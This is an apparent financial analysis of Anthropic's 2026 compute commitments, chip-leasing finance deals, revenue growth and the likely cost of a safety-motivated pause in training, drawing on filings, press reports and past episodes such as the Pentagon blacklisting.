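The first large deal of this kind closed in June 2026. *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes it using Bloomberg's reporting. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the chips. The vehicle buys TPUs, leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent.

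If Anthropic fails to pay the rent for a certain period, the vehicle sells the chips and gives the money to the lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall, but only for the lenders who are repaid first.

| Who put in the money | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom cover a shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of A1 notes, mostly banks | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
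| Holders of A2 notes, including insurers | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| Holders of B notes | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |
| Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, which owns the vehicle | $0.8bn | – | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying before the vehicle had repaid any of its debt, and the chips sold for $20 billion, the holders of the A1 and A2 notes would receive that money and Broadcom would pay them the other $10 billion. (*Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the amount Broadcom guarantees slightly lower, at $29 billion.) Atlas and the holders of the B notes would lose their whole $5.3 billion. Anthropic would lose the chips and would presumably still owe the rent.

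Lenders accepted 5.75% interest with Broadcom's promise and wanted 8.5% without it. The gap is partly because holders of the B notes are repaid last, but it also suggests that lenders are much more confident that Broadcom will pay than that Anthropic will.

A larger deal in October used the same approach. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes committed financing for chips that will start to arrive in 2027, so the lenders have promised the money but may not have paid much of it yet. Broadcom again protects the lenders who are repaid first. Blackstone is repaid after them, and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*, reports that Anthropic offered it a total return of more than 10% to accept that position.

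None of the lease and loan terms that Rijo, Zinner and 董 describe depends on whether Anthropic trains or releases a model, so a pause would not by itself breach them, though a missed payment would. The most likely way for a pause to cause a breach is by reducing sales. Anthropic has $14.8 billion of unused credit, and lenders often require a borrower to keep its cash or profits above some level. If Anthropic's lenders do, a long pause could put it in breach before it missed a payment.

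### Ways out

Anthropic's clearest way out is in its SpaceX agreements. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that it could give notice on one in January 2027 and be out by early April, then give notice on the other in March and be out by the end of May. It would still pay between $12 billion and $19 billion from the start of December, but after that it would save about $3.1 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors assume Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because it costs more each month than any other supplier Anthropic names. SpaceX can end the agreements in the same way, so Anthropic cannot rely on keeping the capacity.

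Most of the $213.8 billion in conditional contracts is less useful as an exit, because Anthropic does not control the conditions. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its site, and Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing. Anthropic also expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027, so losing all these contracts would save it little in the first year of a pause.

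A pause might still make such contracts more likely to fall through. Lenders to these suppliers are in effect relying on Anthropic's ability to pay, and a fall in its sales could make them withdraw. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on 25 October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. The $63 billion deal, announced the next day, suggests lenders will still lend when a company as strong as Broadcom covers the losses.

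Anthropic can also delay buying chips for some of its future sites. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, it secures space in a data centre early, then waits to order chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". If a pause came before it had ordered, it would owe rent on the building but could put off most of the cost of equipping it. This helps protect Anthropic from paying for too much compute, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes on chips it has already agreed to lease.

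Under the $42 billion loan agreement, Anthropic can postpone rent on one of its leases with Broadcom by issuing notes instead of paying cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, added to the debt every quarter, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". After five years, $1 billion of postponed rent grows to about $1.56 billion at 9% and about $1.90 billion at 13%. The higher rate suggests that the two companies thought Anthropic might need to use the notes even when it was in trouble.

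Whether a supplier would agree to accept less money is more speculative. Google and Anthropic have changed their contract several times since signing it in March 2026, so its terms are open to negotiation. But the change between the October and November filings raised Google's minimum by $6.8 billion, and the SpaceX deal has also grown. We can't infer from these increases how a supplier would respond if Anthropic asked for a reduction.

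A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic has some reason to be flexible, and Broadcom has more reason than most. If Anthropic collapsed, Broadcom could lose its rent and whatever it had lent, and would have to cover the lenders' shortfall on chips. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. In a pause, these financial ties might help Anthropic get more time to pay. Breaking a contract without the supplier's agreement would be riskier, because the further funding Google has promised depends partly on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements.

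If Anthropic delayed training, it might not need to leave its contracts, because it could use the spare chips to serve customers. Research and development took about four-fifths of its compute in the first half of the year. If that share held in the third quarter, it came to nearly $8 billion, while Anthropic was buying $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Part of the research compute could have replaced that capacity, so Anthropic would have a clear incentive to use those chips for customers instead. The saving is an inference, because nobody outside the company knows how easily it can switch particular chips from one job to the other.

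A training delay this winter could make it easier for Anthropic to end its SpaceX contract in the spring. Anthropic could serve customers on the chips it had reserved for training and stop paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. This works only while demand for its existing models exceeds supply. It would help much less if Anthropic withheld a release, because most of the training would already be done. Using the training chips this way would make things worse if Anthropic had just withdrawn a popular model and needed less capacity to serve customers.

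Anthropic's remaining option is to rent its spare capacity to someone else, as SpaceX does. SpaceX says in its registration document, quoted in Willison (2026), that it can use its data centres for its own AI, including training a model called Grok 5, while also renting capacity to customers such as Anthropic. At this autumn's prices for short-term compute, Anthropic could probably recover much of its cost, and perhaps make a profit, if its contracts allow it to sublet. None of the published terms described above gives it that right.

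The companies most likely to want the chips are Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic paused alone and rented out its training capacity, it could help them build the models it had just decided were too risky to build itself. If every leading developer paused together, Anthropic would avoid that problem, but it would probably recover very little money because so many developers would be trying to get rid of spare chips at once.

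## How fast must revenue grow to pay the bills?

At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year. To pay for its existing computing contracts without using its savings, it would need annual sales of roughly $160–200 billion by 2030. Most forecasts are higher than that, but customers have promised to buy very little in advance, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

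### Revenue so far

Anthropic publishes both its run-rate revenue and the revenue it has earned under standard accounting rules. It calculates the run-rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Anthropic's revenue run-rate was about $1 billion in late 2024 and $9 billion a year later, according to Rolfes's PitchBook analysis, *Anthropic* (2026). It then rose to $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives $65 billion for July in its profile, *Anthropic*. Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September, and Anthropic's own figure for the end of October is about $81 billion.

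A single good month can raise the run-rate a lot. Its $10 billion jump in October represents less than $1 billion of extra sales that month. Anthropic warns that the run-rate is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it, and that it can include sales to customers later found to have broken the company's rules. Sacra estimates that these customers accounted for 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

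Revenue earned is the better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. The table combines figures from Rijo, Sacra and Tully. Some quarterly figures were calculated by subtracting one published total from another. Adjusted profit does not count staff pay in shares or charitable donations as costs.

| | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue earned | $2.0bn | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
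| Growth on the previous quarter | 48% | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $3.0bn | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | about $0.70 | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | – | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | – | about −$0.6bn | about +$2.2bn | +$2.5bn |

In October, Mowshowitz and others used a preliminary third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion. Anthropic revised it to $16.956 billion in its amended filing of 2 November.

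Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. If sales stayed at October's level, the last quarter would bring in about $20 billion, for a total of about $53 billion for the year. In June, Rolfes expected the year's total to be between $35 billion and $44 billion.

### What the company spends to earn it

About $13.1 billion of the $16.3 billion in first-half revenue came from businesses paying usage fees, and most of the rest came from subscriptions. Costs are less clear. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving and $9.7 billion for research, a total of $12.1 billion, which works out to $1.35 of revenue for each dollar of compute. But Kahn also reports that Anthropic makes more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure.

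The two-dollar figure covers only the second quarter. Tully divides that quarter's revenue by Anthropic's total compute spending, including both research and serving customers, and gets 2.08. The ratio for the first half was about 1.82 because the first quarter was much weaker.

Kahn's $9.7 billion also seems to include more than compute. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in nine months, $9.9 billion of it in the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. If $2.4 billion of that went to serving customers, about $6.5 billion remains for research and anything else. The other $3.2 billion in Kahn's figure is probably salaries and similar research costs. Research would then have taken about 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in that half, rather than the four-fifths you get from Kahn's numbers.

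The cost of serving customers rose 135% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while revenue rose 1,300%.

Anthropic has been close to breaking even this year, with operating losses of $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter. The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching staff donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. But the adjusted margin, which excludes those charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the fall largely to expensive short-term compute.

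Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its profit. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, or about $3.45 billion after spending on equipment, and roughly another $2.7 billion in the third quarter. In the first nine months of 2025, its operations used $2 billion.

Prices are falling too. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that a task costs customers 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. A customer therefore has to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. So far, customers have increased their usage by much more than that.

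### Customers have promised far less than Anthropic owes

Customers had contracts for $10.8 billion of future purchases at the end of June and $13.8 billion at the end of September. The September figure equals less than two and a half months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic expects to pay suppliers $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and its contracted revenue covers about 3% of the larger amount.

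Many customers can cut back or leave at short notice, so Anthropic is offering lower rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. The $3 billion increase over the summer suggests that some are accepting, but Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are growing much faster.

Anthropic's broad customer base gives it some protection. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest accounted for about 25%. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 40 million smaller customers provided 26% of revenue.

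A broad customer base protects Anthropic well if one customer goes bankrupt or changes supplier. It would help much less if a rival released a clearly better model, because all the customers would have the same reason to leave at once.

Anthropic's existing customers are also spending roughly nine times what they spent a year ago, a net revenue retention of about 900%. Rolfes had estimated 140–170% in June. The increase is very good evidence that customers find Claude useful, but it doesn't commit them to keep spending, and Ehsan points out that usage-based revenue can fall as fast as it rose.

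Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, possibly sharply. It also warns that revenue must grow rapidly to pay for its commitments. Both can be true, because growth could slow a lot from this year's pace and still be rapid.

### How much growth the contracts require

Anthropic's costs other than compute, leaving out staff shares and donations, came to about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or 27% of revenue. If that percentage stays the same, Anthropic needs about $1.38 of revenue for every dollar of compute to break even.

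About $381 billion falls due between October 2027 and December 2030, but the published totals don't show how the bills rise over that period. Two simple schedules give a range. If payments were even, Anthropic would pay about $117 billion a year from October 2027. If the bill instead grew by 25% a year from the first year's $70.7 billion, it would reach about $147 billion in 2030. Both schedules add up to $451.6 billion, including the first year.

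| Period | Compute bill for a year | Sales needed to break even | Sales needed to keep the third quarter's margin | Break-even sales compared with October's $81bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71bn | $97bn | $122bn | 1.2 times |
| Even payments, any year from October 2027 to 2030 | $117bn | $161bn | $202bn | 2.0 times |
| Rising payments, 2030 | $147bn | $202bn | $253bn | 2.5 times |

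To break even in the first year, sales must grow by a little over 3% a month from October's level; they grew by 14% in October. With even payments, break-even sales jump by two-thirds in the second year and then stop rising, so a pause in 2027 would come at the worst time. With rising payments, sales have to grow by 25% every year, but Anthropic would have more time to recover from a pause before the largest bills came due. The rising schedule is probably more realistic, because Anthropic's published bills for its longer-term suppliers also rise from 2027 to 2028, although those bills leave out many of the newer contracts.

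Anthropic could also use its savings, which are large enough that it could pay its bills through 2030 without any revenue growth. If its sales stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would have about $59 billion a year for compute after other costs, or $250 billion over the whole period. That is about $201 billion less than its bills. But with the money from November's share sales, Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the shortfall and leave nearly $50 billion.

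So Anthropic could meet the contracts in the $451.6 billion until 2031 without any growth, as long as sales don't fall. This rough calculation ignores tax and the interest Anthropic would earn on its cash. It also leaves out other compute that Anthropic may have to pay for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts estimated payments outside the commitment total at $150 billion to $175 billion. If all of that fell due by 2030, Anthropic would run out of money and need to find at least another $100 billion.

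The assumption that sales hold steady is also doubtful. A company that spent all its savings on chips but could not attract new customers would have little reason to keep training new models, and its existing customers would eventually leave for better ones. Still, Anthropic could survive several years of slow growth, though with difficulty, whereas a fall in sales would be much more dangerous.

### What forecasters expect

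Most forecasts of Anthropic's revenue are well above what it needs to pay for its present contracts. The table puts the break-even figures first.

| | When made | Revenue in 2028 | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even, even payments | – | $161bn | $161bn |
| Break-even, rising payments | – | $129bn | $202bn |
| Anthropic's reported internal forecast | by August 2026 | $190–200bn | – |
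| PitchBook, pessimistic case | June 2026 | – | $150–200bn |
| PitchBook, central case | June 2026 | – | $250–350bn |
| New Street Research | November 2026 | – | over $500bn |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | – | about $685bn |

Duprey (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms*, that the company was targeting $200 billion in revenue for 2028. To get there from about $53 billion this year, Anthropic would have to nearly double its revenue in each of the next two years. Its revenue has grown much faster than that so far, but very few companies have ever grown at that rate from such a large base.

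The Goldman Sachs figure comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*. It deserves the least weight, because Goldman was helping to sell the shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) gives Goldman's forecasts for earlier years as $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. Anthropic will probably beat the 2026 figure. The New Street forecast comes from Seyfferth (2026), *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*. New Street is a research firm that was recommending the shares to its clients.

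PitchBook's forecasts are more cautious, and they predate both the summer's rapid growth and most of the commitments in the filing. Even so, revenue at the top of PitchBook's pessimistic range would almost cover Anthropic's contract payments in 2030 if those payments rise over time. If the payments are spread evenly, revenue in the middle of that range would cover them.

Anthropic needs far more growth to satisfy its shareholders than to pay its suppliers. Rolfes estimated the revenue that would justify May's $965 billion valuation. He assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that Anthropic's cash flow eventually grows by 3% a year. A business that generates $130 billion of spare cash in 2030 is then worth about $1.4 trillion at the start of that year ($130 billion divided by 9%, the return minus the growth rate). Discounted at 12% a year, that is roughly $965 billion in mid-2026.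 If Anthropic keeps 30–35% of its revenue as spare cash, it needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

The shares have since risen a lot. By the same method, justifying the recent value of about $1.6 trillion would take revenue of roughly $570 billion to $750 billion in 2030, close to Goldman's forecast. If a pause left Anthropic with $300 billion of revenue in 2030, the company could pay every supplier in the table of contracts, but its shareholders could still lose more than half their money.

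Goldman also expects Anthropic to be spending nearly $400 billion a year on compute by 2030, when its free cash flow would first turn positive. The contracts behind the $451.6 billion account for $117 billion to $147 billion of the 2030 spending. Anthropic has therefore not yet agreed to buy perhaps half to two-thirds of the compute in Goldman's forecast, depending on how much of the additional $150–175 billion goes ahead. Anthropic would need to grow as fast as Goldman forecasts to pay for that much compute. If it expected slower growth, it could sign fewer contracts, though each year of new contracts leaves it less room to do this.

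### How long a model keeps selling

Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. He concludes that new models seem key to its growth.

The same figure gives a rough idea of how fast sales of older models decline. In April 2026 Anthropic's run-rate was about $30 billion, all from models that were at least six months old by October. If those models provided less than 20% of a run-rate of $71 billion at the end of September, they were bringing in less than about $14 billion a year, so their sales had more than halved in around six months.

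A pause would probably not cut sales that quickly. Many customers who stopped using an older Claude model must have moved to a newer one, since Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled over the same months. Without a newer Claude, some would have stayed with the old model and others would have switched to a competitor. Anthropic has not published figures that separate the two groups, so the estimate is only an upper limit on how fast sales would fall.

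Anthropic also charges much more for its best models. In Sacra's price list, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $50 from Fable 5.1, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $10 from Sonnet 5.5. *Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026), a Morningstar analysis, argues that businesses will keep paying extra for the most capable models, as they have for the best software in other fields for more than two decades. In Khan's account, customers pay for the work a new model can do that earlier ones could not.

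If Khan is right, a pause would lower Anthropic's prices before it reduced the number of customers. A model that was the best available in January might still be good by summer but no longer the best, and Anthropic would have to charge less for it even if no customers left. Competition at the lower end is already strong. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI publish models that other firms can run and adapt, and the coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Moonshot's.

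It is less clear how easily customers would leave. Rolfes argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is built so deeply into the systems businesses use to test and release software that changing models would not dislodge it. He estimated in June that Claude had 54% of the business coding market. Khan is more cautious and describes switching costs as "emerging". He thinks Anthropic's main advantage is its research know-how, which a long pause in training would weaken more directly than it would customers' habits.

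Contrary to Rolfes, Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. A business that already has both set up can easily switch most of its spending from one to the other. It can also switch back, so a customer that leaves during a short pause may return when Anthropic releases a better model.

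## What happened when Anthropic held models back or lost business?

Anthropic's revenue grew through several smaller versions of a pause in 2026. The company chose to delay a training run and some releases. The US government cut it off from some customers and caused it to switch off two models. For a few months, many customers also thought its rivals' models were better.

These episodes were short, though, and a company chooses delays it can withstand. The setbacks Anthropic did not choose are better evidence in that respect, because it did not control their timing. The last column of the table gives the run-rate revenue figure closest in date to each episode.

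| Episode | What stopped | How long | Loss | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos | General sale of the model | Still restricted in early June | No figure | $30bn in April, $47bn in late May |
| Pentagon designation | Sales to federal agencies and some contractors | From late February, partly blocked in late March | Anthropic forecast hundreds of millions to several billion dollars for 2026 | $14bn in February, $47bn in late May |
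| Action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Serving both models to anyone | From June, over by October | No figure | $47bn in late May, $65bn in July |
| Rivals' models pull ahead | Nothing | Roughly July to September | Perhaps $1.5bn to $11bn of sales | $65bn in July, $71bn in September |
| Release delays | Launch of some new models | Autumn 2026 | No figure | $71bn in September, $81bn in October |
| Training delay | Start of the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks from November | No figure | Too early to tell |

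### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the top US developers usually catch up with each other within months, and Chinese developers usually trail them by a year at most. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, and about an eighth of a one-year lead over a Chinese developer.

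Anthropic's delay covers only pretraining, so the rest of its research continued, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Anthropic also kept selling all its products, so it should have lost no sales in November or December.

Some press coverage made the decision sound more expensive than that. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) began by reporting that the company was pausing the release of its latest model, but Anthropic had not yet pretrained that model and so had no release to pause. The confusion probably arose because Anthropic had also held back some finished models that autumn, a separate and potentially more costly decision.

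The training delay may not have cost Anthropic anything. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time and compute on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because they can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start the delayed training.

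Anthropic could also have used the chips to serve customers. That would have saved it at most about $2.3 billion, which is what it paid for short-term compute every six weeks in the third quarter. The saving would probably have been much smaller, since other research projects would have needed the same chips.

Even if Anthropic kept every chip busy, its next model may come out six weeks late, which would delay the new sales by six weeks too. Archimedes's doubt is strongest if the November date was never realistic. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone inside the company would expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. That is some reassurance about outright deception, but employees would have little to expose if the delay were real and didn't cost Anthropic much money.

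A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wrote that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. If he is right, the six-week delay set Anthropic back less relative to competitors than a unilateral delay normally would. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. A second postponement would be harder to fit into a normal schedule.

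### Staff transfers and late releases

Dearnaley's main reply to the doubters was that Anthropic, besides delaying a training run, was moving many of its researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and serve its models, to work indefinitely on alignment (making models behave as their developers and users intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. The company is now moving more than 100 others, according to the same article. They include several of the most senior people in charge of improving its models' capabilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

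Anthropic still pays the people it transferred, so the transfers barely change its costs. But it loses the work they would have done on future models, and will keep losing it after pretraining starts in January, so the transfers could easily hurt Anthropic more than the six weeks. The transfers also have some commercial value. Preventing theft of its models protects a company's main asset, and better safeguards let it release models it would otherwise have to hold back.

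In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. He called these "costly delays", and they probably were, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. But its run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October, so if the delays overlapped with that month, they did not stop revenue from growing very quickly.

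Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. This doesn't directly reduce sales, but it may slow research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data this autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ortutay reports that METR's researchers credited much of the increase to help from AI. At double the speed, a complete six-week stop would lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year ago.

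The last of the new measures is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to improve later ones. If it trained four such models a year, its researchers would spend about eight weeks working with their second-best model, which seems a fairly small loss. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying alone.

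### Why did the shares rise?

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan. They closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, and the company's market value rose by about $190 billion to $1.42 trillion, according to 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026).

Investors already knew about the delay when trading began at 9:30 a.m. in New York, because Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, had reported it shortly after 9:00. So the opening price reflects that news, but also a lot of other news.

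Rumors had circulated all weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. On the Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Tangermann (2026, *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*) considers this the most important of several reasons for the jump. Shares in computer security companies also rose that day, Cloudflare by 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks by 10.1%. News about encryption might explain those gains, but a six-week delay at Anthropic hardly would.

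Other technology shares also rose, with the Nasdaq index up 1.45% and Alphabet up 7.4%. Some investors were probably also looking for a bargain, since Anthropic's shares had fallen below their IPO price the week before. The shares had already gained 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Tangermann puts the five-day rise at 36%, and about half of it came before Amodei published his essay.

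정 mentions another interpretation, that the safety measures made investors trust the company more. This could be true, since businesses that depend on Claude might well prefer a supplier that is careful about security. But we can't separate this effect from the others by looking at the share price.

The shares had also been trading for only seven days, and the price moved by more than 10% on at least four of them. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reported one such fall on the second day. If the delay had reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, or about $60 billion, nobody could have distinguished that loss from swings of this size. The rise is reasonable evidence that investors would not abandon Anthropic at the first mention of a safety delay, but it is very weak evidence about how they would react to a six-month delay or one that took a popular model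 off sale.

### Earlier restraint

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in 2022 but held it back from the public for months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Nobody can reliably estimate how much money the delay cost Anthropic.

More recently, Anthropic at first offered Mythos, one of its most capable lines of models, only to selected organizations through a program called Glasswing. On 2 June 2026 it extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months. If that was right, restricting Mythos used up part of the short period in which Anthropic could have charged the most for it.

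Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $30 billion to $47 billion between April and late May, despite the restriction on Mythos. One likely reason the restriction did so little visible damage is that the company was short of compute. Selling Mythos to everyone would have required chips that were already earning money from other Claude models. The restriction therefore cost Anthropic only the difference between what those chips earned and what they could have earned running Mythos. In a long pause, Anthropic might have plenty of spare compute, and holding back a model would then cost it nearly all the revenue that model could have brought in.

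Anthropic also gives up money when it turns customers away. Sacra estimates that customers later found to have broken the company's rules provided 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. If Anthropic closes those accounts, it loses sales at about that rate. Few of these closures are likely to be great sacrifices for principle, since any company would want to remove fraudulent users, but the total shows that Anthropic can lose a few percent of its sales this way and keep growing.

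Amodei claims more broadly in his November essay that "at many points we have given up revenue" or part of the company's lead for the sake of its mission, though he does not give a sum there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. In other cases, he thinks, circumstances leave it no alternative, so an outsider may give it credit for a choice it never had.

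### The Pentagon's blacklisting

The best-documented loss came from a dispute over the limits Anthropic sets on military use of Claude. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

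Anthropic sued, and its executives had to tell the court how much money the company could lose. The table uses the extracts in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of continuing contracts.

| Part of the business | What Anthropic expected to lose |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150m of annual recurring revenue, immediately |
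| All work for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue |
| All government customers | Much or all of $500m or more in annual recurring revenue, if defense contractors left |
| Companies that depend on the Pentagon | 50–100% of what they spent with Anthropic |
| The whole company | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue |

The estimates vary so much because they depend on how customers interpreted the order. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, who told the court that the company would lose hundreds of millions if customers stopped using Claude in their Pentagon work but kept using it elsewhere. He said it would lose billions if many of them decided that any dealings with Anthropic could make them lose government contracts.

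One partner had already switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in sales. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract and another halved a $10 million one. Together these amounts come to roughly $300 million if none of them overlap, or about 0.6% of the revenue Anthropic is likely to earn this year. Anthropic had hoped for most of this money, but customers had not agreed to pay it.

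Anthropic had a good reason to stress the worst case, because it was asking a judge to act quickly to prevent serious harm. A few days earlier, Amodei had reassured customers, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both statements could be true, since a customer may be free to use Claude and still be afraid to. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts.

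The worst case was never fully tested, because a judge blocked one of the two designations on 26 March, about four weeks after the dispute began. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the other designation rested on a different law, and that case went to a different court. In late August the first judge ruled for Anthropic and called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in the other case (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

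Meanwhile, Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and late May. It would presumably have grown a little faster without the dispute, but the difference is too small to show in the totals.

Rao had also warned the court that if customers left, investors might provide less money, which would cause Anthropic to fall behind in compute and lose more customers. This did not happen either. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at more than twice its February valuation.

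Rao wrote that investors provide capital because "they believe Anthropic's models will remain at or near the frontier", and this reason matters more for a pause than his forecasts do. A long unilateral pause in training would give investors reason to doubt that belief, whereas the Pentagon's action did not, because the models were as good as before. Anthropic is better protected now than it was in March, because it has about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments and could go for some time without raising more from investors.

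### Two models switched off

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including those in the United States, to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic put the models back on sale, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

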